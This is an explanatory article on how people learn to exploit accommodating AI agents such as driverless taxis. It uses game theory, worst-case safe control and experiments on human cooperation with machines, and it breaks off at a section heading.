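# Keeping AI agents from being exploited by self-seeking people in repeated encounters

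## How an accommodating agent comes to be exploited

Some AI agents deal repeatedly with the same people or the same population, as driverless cars do in traffic and bargaining programs do with a firm's regular customers. Designers tend to make such agents accommodating, so that they give way when interests conflict. People who notice this can use it for their own advantage, which makes the agent worse at its task and, on a road, can increase the danger for everyone. Research on preventing this draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps physical systems within set limits, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

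Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, noticed how long Waymo's driverless taxis wait at stop signs. She said in a TikTok video that she now goes first even when it is the taxi's turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop", according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. One video is weak evidence about drivers in general, but road data suggest the same pattern.

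Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short traffic recordings published by Waymo for cut-ins, where a human driver changes lanes directly in front of another vehicle. They found 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars. Most of the difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%).

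Some of these drivers may be exploiting a car they know will not contest the gap. Others may have learned that it brakes smoothly, which makes a shorter gap in front of it less risky. Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead of them, which may invite closer merging. The recordings show trajectories but not motives, so Alhuraish and colleagues cannot say how much each explanation contributes. Experiments do confirm that the car's behaviour affects how people drive around it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports "right-of-way bullying" in an online driving experiment. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that drivers in a simulator respond differently to yielding and non-yielding cars.

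A partner *exploits* an agent when they act selfishly because they know the agent is accommodating, and gain at its expense. Rojas exploits the car by taking its turn, but a driver who merges closely and leaves the car no worse off does not. Exploitation does not require ill will. A *self-seeking partner* is just a person who chooses whatever benefits them most in the short run, given what they have learned about the agent. In an encounter, each side has two basic moves, to *yield* (give way) or to *push* (insist). Game theorists usually call these "cooperate" and "defect".

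A person cannot exploit an accommodating agent at a first meeting, because they do not yet know what it will do. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni et al., 2023) presents a mathematical model of the problem, which assumes that a person who meets one cautious car will leave it alone. The person starts to push only after enough meetings to be confident that the car always gives way. People learn this faster from a fleet, because its cars share their software and a driver who has met forty of them has in effect met one agent forty times.

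Human drivers' unreliability protects them from exploitation by pedestrians. Millard-Ball argued in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that pedestrians mostly yield to cars today, even with the right of way, because the next driver might be drunk or distracted. If a car is certain to yield, a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it, provided it has room to brake. Millard-Ball expected this mainly to slow traffic, with cars crawling through dense city centres while people cross at will.

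What people have learned about an agent can also go out of date. Bindley reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that Waymo has made its cars "confidently assertive". In an interview, WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley explained that when two cars reached a four-way stop together, the older Waymos would always let the other driver go, while the newer ones are more likely to take their turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic; he did not give exploitation as the reason for the change. The company also reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, so any advantage people took of the polite cars did not make them more dangerous than cars driven by people.

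### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether and how an agent can discourage pushing depends on what each side gains from each combination of moves, which a payoff table lists. In a *game of chicken*, a player does better by pushing if the partner yields, but by yielding if the partner pushes. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a player does better by pushing whatever the partner does, though both do better if both yield than if both push.

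| Moves | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 each | 3 each |
| One yields, one pushes | 1 for yielding, 5 for pushing | 0 for yielding, 5 for pushing |
| Both push | 0 each | 1 each |

The prisoner's dilemma figures come from New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. The illustrative figures for chicken swap the two lowest payoffs, so a player facing a defector does better by yielding than by defecting too.

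A *best response* is the move that earns a player the most against a given move by the other side. The best response to someone who yields is to push in both games, which earns 5 instead of 3. The best response to someone who pushes is to yield in chicken, which earns 1, since a second push means a collision or a standoff and earns 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is to push back, which earns 1 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both push. In chicken, either outcome where one side pushes and the other yields is an equilibrium.

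Exploitation is so stable in chicken because, once people have learned to push against a car that always yields, yielding is the car's best response in any single encounter. It earns 1, and pushing would earn 0. A designer who wants a different pattern has to accept worse results until people notice that the car has changed.

They need to notice a *mixed strategy*, which picks between the moves at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the agent in chicken yields with probability q. A partner who yields earns 3 when the agent yields and 1 when it pushes, for an average of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. A partner who pushes earns 5 when the agent yields and 0 when it pushes, for an average of 5q. The partner earns the same either way when q is one third, which is called the *indifference point*. If the agent yields less often than that, a self-seeking partner does better by yielding.

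In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3q for yielding and 1 + 4q for pushing, so pushing earns more at every value of q.

| How often the agent yields | Chicken: partner's average from yielding / pushing | Prisoner's dilemma: partner's average from yielding / pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Half the time | 2 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 3 |
| One time in five | 1.4 / 1 | 0.6 / 1.8 |
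| Never | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

In chicken, an agent that sometimes pushes can make yielding worthwhile for the other side. But the designer should not aim only for equilibrium. It is another Nash equilibrium for each side to yield exactly one third of the time, and both then push in four encounters out of nine. The argument also depends on how people perceive the payoffs. A driver who is sure that the car will brake at the last moment does not expect the 0 for a double push, so for that driver the game is no longer chicken.

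In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the partner does better by pushing than by yielding, whatever fixed mixture of moves the agent uses. Repetition alone does not change this, because an agent that yields at a fixed rate gives its partner the same choice each time. The agent needs a *conditional strategy*, whose next move depends on what the partner did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that a player in a repeated game can use the current move to reward or punish earlier ones. The best-known example is tit for tat, which yields first and then copies the partner's last move. Against it, someone who always pushes earns 5 once and 1 every time after that. Someone who always yields earns 3 every time and has the higher total from the third encounter on.

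### Two meanings of "safe"

Engineers and game theorists mean different things by a safe policy. For an engineer, a safe policy keeps *physical risk* low, where physical risk is the probability that an encounter ends in harm such as a crash. For a game theorist, a safe policy secures the *guaranteed payoff*, which is the most an agent can be sure of getting whatever its partner does. This is also called the maximin or security value, and the policy that secures it is the one whose worst result is best. In the chicken table, an agent that yields never gets less than 1, while one that pushes may get 0, so always yielding is safe in this sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safe policy is always to push.

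An agent that always yields can guarantee itself a minimum payoff and still face a growing physical risk. Zhang and colleagues simulated a driverless car and a human-driven car meeting on a narrow road edged with gravel. In one version, a car that yields earns 65.51 if the human yields too and 17.93 if the human pushes. A car that pushes earns 96.8 if the human yields but loses 69.23 if the human pushes too. Always yielding therefore guarantees the car at least 17.93. But as people learn to push, the physical risk per encounter rises about 40%, from 0.00078 to 0.00109. The people in the model do not take this risk into account. Zhang and colleagues keep it separate from the payoffs because, they argue, drivers can hardly estimate the chance of a rare crash from their own experience.

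If the car instead yields 73% of the time, the same figures imply that people average 52.7 by yielding and 52.0 by pushing. Self-seeking people will then yield, and physical risk is about 0.00086, well below the level when the car always yields. This benefit depends entirely on people responding to a difference of less than one point. The car has also given up its guarantee, so it loses 5.6 on average against a person who pushes regardless. Physical risk with such a person is about 0.0012, which is higher than if the car had always yielded.

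Exploitation does not always raise physical risk. In the version that Zhang and colleagues liken to a high-speed lane change, an encounter is less risky when one car pushes and the other yields (0.00044) than when both yield (0.00057). In that case, the accommodating agent may be losing out without endangering anyone.

### Worst-case safe control

Many accommodating agents come from a respected engineering tradition called *worst-case safe control*, which keeps a safety margin against the most dangerous thing the person might do. The margin is needed because an action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating doesn't cause an immediate collision, but a few moments later braking can no longer prevent one.

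Engineers therefore treat the person as an adversary trying to cause harm, and work out the set of states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the machine can avoid that harm whatever the person does. A *safety filter* then checks each action that the machine's ordinary planner proposes, and replaces any that would lead out of the set.

The worst-case method does not need a good model of human behaviour, which engineers have mostly lacked. It needs only limits on what the other party can do, such as an aircraft's maximum thrust in the analysis of mid-air collisions. Its guarantee covers both reckless and careful people who stay within those limits. A filter can also be added to software that somebody else designed. The algorithm in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), for example, overrides an arbitrary controller as needed to keep the robot safe. The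 familiar drawback, which Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge, is that rigid pessimism about people often makes machines too conservative even in ordinary encounters.

Exploitation is a further drawback, which the standard calculation leaves out. The safe set covers what a person might do in this encounter, but not how the person will drive next month after learning the car's habits. Zhang and colleagues represent worst-case safe control by an agent that always yields, and prove that in the game of chicken such an agent ends up facing only people who push. This is a simplification, because a real filter steps in only when an action would take the car out of the safe set, so a car with one can still take its turn at a stop sign. But the more pessimistic the limits are, the more often the car has to give way and the more it behaves like the agent that always yields.

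The filter also limits how far a car can go in punishing bullies. If a car always brakes to avoid a crash, a person who knows this may refuse to yield when it pushes back. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* leaves to future work how punishing bullies would interact with hard-coded safety features.

A designer who wants to keep the protection without inviting abuse must make several decisions, roughly in this order. The designer must first find out whether people take advantage of the agent once they know its habits. If they do, the designer should write down what each side earns, how much physical risk each combination of moves carries and how people adapt. This also settles whether the encounter is chicken or a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken the designer then decides how often the agent should yield, and in a prisoner's dilemma how it should answer selfish moves.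 Because partners differ, the designer must also decide how much the agent may lose while it learns whom it is dealing with, and how it can keep influencing people who are also learning about it. These decisions apply to agents that bargain in words as well as to those that drive. Finally, the designer must choose how much *performance*, the reward earned in the task by the agent alone or by both parties together, to give up for a given reduction in physical risk, and measure both well enough to know how much of each is being traded.

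## Testing whether people will take advantage of the agent

Traffic recordings show how closely people merge in front of a driverless car, but not why. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs for each move and can ask people what they expect their partner to do. Someone who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is taking advantage of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects because they expect the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves.

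*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments of this kind with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent, and knew which. They earned $0.50 plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on the outcome. The AI was a simple program that yielded as often as people had yielded to each other in the same game.

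### One-shot games

The largest difference appeared in the Trust game. The first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second. The second player can then split the proceeds, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. A point was worth two cents. The second player is much like a driver who sees a Waymo waiting at a stop sign, because the other side has already given way and taking advantage carries no risk. The share of second players who split the points was 75% with a human and 34% with the AI.

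In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, both players choose at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. People again yielded less to the AI than to humans, although they expected both to yield about equally often.

| Game | Yielded to a human | Yielded to the AI | Expected a human to yield | Expected the AI to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
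| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |

The Trust result is much firmer than the other two. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of 41 points between groups of about 75 people, but a gap of 13 points is near the smallest that can be detected with groups of about 100. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only lower cooperation with the AI, and obtained p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. Two-sided tests would put both slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

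Designers should also look at how people treated each other. A quarter of second players took everything from a human who had trusted them, and half the players defected against a human in the prisoner's dilemma. These people would take advantage of an agent that always yields, even if they treated it no differently from a person.

However, many people were less selfish than the self-seeking partner in Zhang and colleagues' model. In the game of chicken, the AI yielded 69% of the time. Given the payoffs (70 points each if both yield, 100 for pushing and 20 for yielding if only one pushes, and nothing if both push), pushing earned 69 points on average and yielding about 55. More than half of the players yielded anyway. Some may have wanted to avoid the risk of getting nothing, but a third of second players in the Trust game split the points with the AI even though they faced no such risk.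 A model in which everyone pushes whenever pushing earns more will therefore overestimate how many people do so, at least at a first meeting.

### Why people yield less to machines

Players' predictions are evidence against the idea that people push because they expect a machine to be selfish. Among players who expected their partner to yield, 71% yielded to a human and 54% to the AI in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which pools 162 studies, also reports that people behave less generously towards artificial agents but trust them about as much as they trust humans. By contrast, earlier research that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people cooperate less with human members of another group because they expect less cooperation from them.

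People might instead want to beat the machine. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, pushing against a partner who yields both earns more money and leaves the partner behind, so it is hard to tell whether a player wants the money or the win. Karpus and colleagues separated these motives with the game Stag Hunt. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Someone who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gets 50 points less than they would by cooperating, but finishes 50 ahead of the partner. If people mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would defect more often against the AI than against a human. 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 205.

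Among players who expected cooperation, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with a human. Karpus and colleagues attributed this small gap to people being less sure of their prediction about the AI. A few people may still enjoy beating a machine, but most cooperated when it benefited them. Those who cooperated with the AI were more likely to cite their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to cite the interest of both players.

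The remaining explanation is that people feel little guilt about taking from a machine. Karpus and colleagues designed another game, Reciprocity, in which the partner does the participant a clear favour. The partner could safely end the game but instead gives the participant the final decision, even though the partner cannot earn more by doing so. The participant can then split the money, $1 each, or take $2 and leave the partner nothing. When the partner was human, 43% of participants split the money, compared with 22% when it was the AI. Those who took everything from the AI reported feeling much less guilty than those who took everything from a human.

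The guilt result is suggestive, but people reported their feelings after they had chosen. Feeling little guilt may have made them more willing to exploit the AI, or they may have already excused what they did by the time they were asked. A simpler explanation is that in most of these experiments, nobody received the AI's points. A second player in the Trust game who split with a human gave up 30 points so that another person could have 70. Splitting with the AI meant giving up 30 points for no one's benefit, so even a generous person could reasonably take the 100.

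Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in four replications with 636 people, half of whom learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game. But in Chicken they yielded more than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. This weakens the evidence of exploitation in Chicken, the game that most resembles a contest over right of way.

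An institution is also a remote beneficiary, whereas the artificial agent in *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a human. In single games, people cooperated with the agent as readily as with a human partner, which conflicts with the 2021 result. In repeated games, they cooperated with it less. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also compared people's choices with what they expected their partner to do. People who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit the agent than a human, even though the agent was playing for someone.

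Perhaps people hold back at first when they know another person stands to lose, and this restraint wears off. The difference between the single-game results could equally be chance, since the original gap was modest. Other research on beneficiaries is also mixed. In some experiments, people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined another person's earnings. But *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people respond with less trust, fairness and cooperation when ChatGPT makes their partner's decisions.

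### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence comes from Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the Americans in the 2021 experiments. In the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese second players split the points with a human and 56% with the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner were nearly the same, at 41% and 42%.

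Japanese participants who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans who did, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis may become common in Tokyo before New York, if people behave on the road as they do in these games.

The evidence that Japanese people exploit machines *less* than Americans do is stronger than the evidence that they do not exploit them at all. The ten-point gap among Japanese participants in the Trust game is in the usual direction, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference between the countries is clear in the Trust game but not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma. The American data date from 2019 and the Japanese data from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. The timing probably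 does not explain the Trust result, since Americans who played the game in 2020 still exploited the AI.

Earlier evidence on Japan is less favourable. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that people in both Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans. Giving the machine a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity reduced the difference. A designer therefore cannot assume from the country alone that people will not exploit an agent.

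Even within one country, results vary with how the experimenter presents the agent. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi and colleagues (2025) gave human and AI partners gender labels in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 people. Participants exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled humans. Overall cooperation with humans and AI, however, did not differ significantly.

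### Repeated games

A driver or a regular customer meets the agent many times, so repeated games are closer to the designer's problem. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds, half with a human partner and half with a bot. The experimenters told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot and told the rest the opposite, which separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of people's beliefs about what the partner is.

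The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans, mainly because the bot sustained cooperation better than people, whose cooperation with each other declined over the game. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled the bot's advantage. A bot that people took for a human got more cooperation than a real human did. A known bot got less until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

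The penalty was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before, and lasted until the end of the 50 rounds despite the bot's cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human, but these participants behaved like those who had received no advice.

It is less clear that people were *exploiting* the bot. S++ punishes partners who keep defecting, and participants who cooperated more with it tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), so many defectors were probably hurting themselves as well as the bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute the defection to prejudice, which a self-seeking partner with accurate information would have overcome. The experiment does show that people may treat an agent worse than they would treat a human who used the same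 sensible conditional strategy.

Bad treatment can also change how a learning agent behaves. S++ keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect, and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as the estimate falls. The estimate fell when S++ played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot.

Hiding the agent's nature would avoid the penalty, but it would deceive people and would be impossible for a car with an empty driver's seat. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that asking someone's permission to let a machine pass as human would reveal that it is a machine, so the public would have to agree to the practice in advance. Karpus and colleagues also object in their 2021 study that people who can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a machine might start to exploit humans more as well.

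Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared algorithms that imitate people with algorithms that maximise profit in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that people's cooperation depended on the type of opponent and its strategy. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that a single exchange of messages raised cooperation with a language model.

### Groups that include a machine

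*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested whether an agent's good example makes people more cooperative. The experiment used networks of 16 people, each linked to a few of the others. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents, or keep the money. Without bots, the share of people who paid fell from 65% to 36%. Giving each person an extra neighbour, a bot that always paid, made no material difference to the decline, and bots that played tit for tat didn't either.

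Cooperation rose only when the bots also changed who was connected to whom. In one version, each bot always paid and offered its human neighbour the chance to cut a link with someone who had kept the money. Cooperation rose from 60% to 79%, and the method also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots. In another, the bots offered people, including defectors, new links to cooperators, and cooperation fell from 70% to 32%. An online marketplace could use the first method by helping customers avoid bad traders, but a car could not use it because it cannot choose who else is on the road.

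The failure of the always-cooperating bots is not evidence that people exploited them because they were machines. The players in those sessions did not know any bots were present. They also had to treat all their neighbours alike, so nobody could take advantage of a bot while cooperating with everyone else.

The same point helps explain an apparent conflict with the other experiments. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a bot in a ten-round game and told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was AI. Each round, players chose how many of their 100 tokens to keep and how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. A player got back only 0.375 of each token contributed. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by just 0.4 tokens (90% confidence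 interval about −3.8 to +3.0).

But players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed. It made no significant difference whether the bot always gave everything, matched the others or gave nothing. People cannot learn to exploit an accommodating member without seeing that it is accommodating. Mutzner and colleagues limit their finding to groups with this kind of anonymous feedback.

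The human majority may also have helped, since people do cooperate less in groups where they assume that all their partners are machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied almost 2,000 people in a repeated game of this type. Cooperation rose when players could reward each other and when they could punish each other, but the gap between machine and human partners closed only when they could do both.

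### What small, single games can predict

A one-shot game measures how tempted people are to exploit an agent, but not how quickly they discover its habits or whether they change their behavior when it resists. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how people will treat an agent that uses a conditional strategy. They are a better guide for an agent that always yields, because people who have learned that it does so repeatedly face the second player's choice in the Trust game.

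Testing an agent only in one-shot games can miss effects that appear when people play with it repeatedly. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference between human and artificial partners in one-shot games but a clear one in repeated games. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no significant penalty until the second round.

The stakes were also very low. Taking everything in the Trust game earned a player an extra 60 cents, and the worst result in chicken was losing a bonus. On a road, pushing ahead might save a few seconds or cause a crash. People may well be more careful there, unless they are sure that the car will stop. The partners in these games were also anonymous, whereas passengers in either car may be watching when a driver cuts in front of a taxi. Experiments with physical vehicles are rarer. One of them, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination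 experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), found that automatic safety systems can weaken reciprocity between the people driving.

These games are most useful for comparing conditions, such as two versions of an agent or two groups of people. Their percentages should not go into a model of traffic. We can't infer much about how many drivers will yield at a junction from the finding that 56% of people yielded to an AI in the game of chicken, because the payoffs, the risks and the people are all different.

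### Whether exploiting a machine matters

Some people will reply that taking advantage of a machine is not wrong, because it has no feelings to hurt and someone who takes 100 points instead of 70 from a program harms nobody. The researchers largely accept this. Karpus and colleagues (2021) grant that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues write that discrimination against human groups is a serious problem but "discrimination toward machines is not".

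This is a fair defence of the participants in most of these experiments, but not of someone who exploits a deployed agent, because that agent works for somebody. If drivers keep cutting in front of a taxi, its passenger arrives late and its owner completes fewer trips. If customers learn that a bargaining program always gives in, the firm earns less or raises its prices for people who bargain less hard. In the narrow-road model by Zhang and colleagues, pushing also raises the physical risk to both drivers. The objection to exploitation is therefore that it harms people, and it holds whether or not machines have feelings.

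A firm might therefore reduce exploitation by making the people an agent serves visible, for instance with a sign that a taxi is carrying a passenger. The evidence that this would work is weak, since participants in repeated games exploited an agent even when it acted for a human. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to decide to exploit AI if companies and legislators publicise that it will be benevolent by default.

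### A test before deployment

A designer can learn a lot about whether people will exploit an agent by using a repeated game or a simulator before releasing it. The test should use the policy the designer plans to deploy and participants from the place where the agent will operate.

1. Assign people at random to three groups. One meets the planned agent and knows that it is a machine, another meets human partners in the same task, and the last meets a version of the agent that yields less often. The human group shows how much pushing to expect anyway. The last group shows whether people respond to the agent's habits, which they must do if a change of policy is to help.
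2. Let each person meet the agent many times, without announcing the last encounter, and let them see what it does each time. Fifty rounds are practical in an online game. A simulator session will have to be shorter, so a designer might invite some people back a week later.
3. Pay people according to their results, and make the agent's losses fall on a real person whom the instructions mention. Otherwise participants can correctly conclude that nobody loses.
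4. Before some of the encounters, ask people what they expect the agent to do. The main measure is how often they push when they expect it to yield, and whether this rises from the first few encounters to the last few. Asking every time might itself suggest the idea of exploiting the agent.
5. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the test was too small, as the Japanese experiment illustrates. Mutzner and colleagues dealt with this by using an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen limit. To rule out a difference of ten percentage points between two groups, a designer would need about 430 people in each, if each person makes one choice and about half of them yield. That gives an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no difference. Repeated choices by the same person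 add information, but they do not count as separate people.

If pushing rises with experience against the planned agent and stays lower against the version that yields less, people are learning to exploit the planned agent. If pushing is equally common in all three groups and does not rise, the agent's partners are selfish, but there is no evidence that its habits made them so. A rise against both versions would suggest that the version that yields less still yields too often, or that people do not believe it will push.

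## Writing down payoffs, risk and the way people adapt

If a test shows that people push more as they get to know an agent, the designer needs a model to predict how far the pushing will go. Zhang and colleagues' model covers what each side gains, how likely a crash is, and how people change their behaviour with experience.

### Rewards and risks

The model has large populations of people and agents, and each encounter pairs one person with one agent. Both decide beforehand whether to yield or push, and neither switches during the encounter. A share p of people yield, and agents yield with probability q. The designer sets q, while p changes as people learn.

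One table holds the rewards. R(YP) is the average reward for yielding to a partner who pushes, and R(PY) is the average reward for pushing against a partner who yields. R(YY) and R(PP) are the rewards when both sides make the same move. People and agents have the same table. A second table holds the physical risk, W, which is the probability that either car crashes. It has only three entries, because it makes no difference which side pushes. The average risk per encounter is:

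W = pq · W(YY) + [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] · W(YP) + (1 − p)(1 − q) · W(PP)

People in the model respond to the rewards but not to this risk. Crashes are rare, and Zhang and colleagues add that drivers who crash may drop out of the population, so their experience is lost. A fleet operator, however, can estimate the risk from the records of all its cars. Any danger that drivers take into account belongs in the reward table.

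A lot depends on this assumption. In the model's first example, a person who pushes against a car that always yields gains 31.29 points and raises the risk of a crash by 0.00031. If that person bore the whole increase in risk, they would have to lose about 100,000 points in a crash for yielding to be the better choice. That is roughly a thousand times the best reward available in one encounter. Many drivers would probably rather lose a few seconds a thousand times than crash once, so some might stop pushing if they knew the risk.

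The model makes two assumptions about the rewards:

- R(PY) > R(YY): pushing earns more against a partner who yields.
- R(YP) > R(PP): yielding earns more against a partner who pushes.

Together these inequalities make the encounter a game of chicken. The second is reversed in a prisoner's dilemma, so the results below do not apply there.

### Four types of encounter

If one side pushes when both could have yielded, the total reward for the two sides may rise or fall, and so may the physical risk. This gives four types of encounter, each with an example from driving. In all four, total reward is lowest and risk is highest when both sides push.

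| Type | Total reward if one side pushes | Physical risk if one side pushes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls | Rises | At a stop sign, a car that goes out of turn disrupts traffic and may hit a car that is crossing normally |
| B | Falls | Falls | On a narrow road with falling rocks, one car pushing settles the order sooner, so both spend less time in danger |
| C | Rises | Rises | In a lane change, a car that refuses to yield saves time but is more likely to crash |
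| D | Rises | Falls | In a high-speed lane change, slowing down to yield is itself dangerous |

The outcome with the higher total reward is also the safer one in Types A and D, but in Types B and C the designer has to trade total reward against safety.

The numbers for each type come from the narrow-road simulation by Zhang and colleagues. If both cars yield, they slow down and pass each other on the paved part. If only one yields, it has to drive slowly along the gravel while the other takes the middle of the road. If both push, they pass at full speed. Random disturbances to steering and speed can send a car onto the gravel, where it may crash if it is going too fast. A car's reward is the distance it covers minus the cost of the fuel it uses to accelerate.

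| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(YY), both yield | 65.51 | 53.53 | 60.29 | 56.13 |
| R(YP), yielding to a push | 17.93 | −0.05 | 40.79 | 49.87 |
| R(PY), pushing against a yield | 96.8 | 68.7 | 95.28 | 88.24 |
| R(PP), both push | −69.23 | −264.59 | 40.31 | 43.49 |
| W(YY), both yield | 0.00078 | 0.00147 | 0.00058 | 0.00057 |
| W(YP), one pushes | 0.00109 | 0.00134 | 0.00073 | 0.00044 |
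| W(PP), both push | 0.00147 | 0.00172 | 0.0015 | 0.00077 |

All four columns come from this one road, with different settings for speed, fuel cost and the size of the disturbances, so the Type A figures do not describe a real stop sign. The large losses from a double push in Types A and B come from fuel rather than crashes, because cars that keep straying onto the gravel have to slow down and accelerate again.

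### The indifference point

The calculation that gave one third for the first chicken table works for any game of chicken. A person who yields earns qR(YY) + (1 − q)R(YP) on average, and a person who pushes earns qR(PY) + (1 − q)R(PP). The *payoff advantage of yielding*, A, is the first average minus the second.

It is easier to read in terms of two quantities. The *temptation*, T = R(PY) − R(YY), is what a person gains by pushing against an agent that yields. The *standoff cost*, S = R(YP) − R(PP), is what a person loses by pushing against an agent that pushes. The model's two assumptions make both of them positive. The payoff advantage is then:

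A = (1 − q)S − qT

If the agent never yields, A equals S and yielding is better. If the agent always yields, A equals −T and pushing is better. In between, A falls in a straight line as q rises, so it is zero at exactly one point. Setting A to zero gives the indifference point:

L = S / (S + T)

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T | 31.29 | 15.17 | 34.99 | 32.11 |
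| Standoff cost, S | 87.16 | 264.54 | 0.48 | 6.38 |
| Indifference point, L | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.17 |

A Type B agent can yield 94% of the time and people will still do better by yielding. A Type C agent has to push almost every time to make yielding the better choice, because a person who meets a push loses only half a point by pushing back instead of yielding. If R(PP) were half a point higher, Type C would not be a game of chicken.

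Small details of the road can change L a lot. Types A and C have the same disturbances and the same full speed. The main difference is that a car on the gravel can travel at speed 4 in Type C but only at speed 2 in Type A, which is enough to lower L from 0.74 to 0.014. A designer who measures the loss from a standoff badly could therefore choose a yielding rate that is far too high. L depends only on what people earn, so the designer can calculate it without knowing the agent's own payoffs, though those payoffs determine whether pushing that often is worthwhile.

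### Three rules for how people adapt

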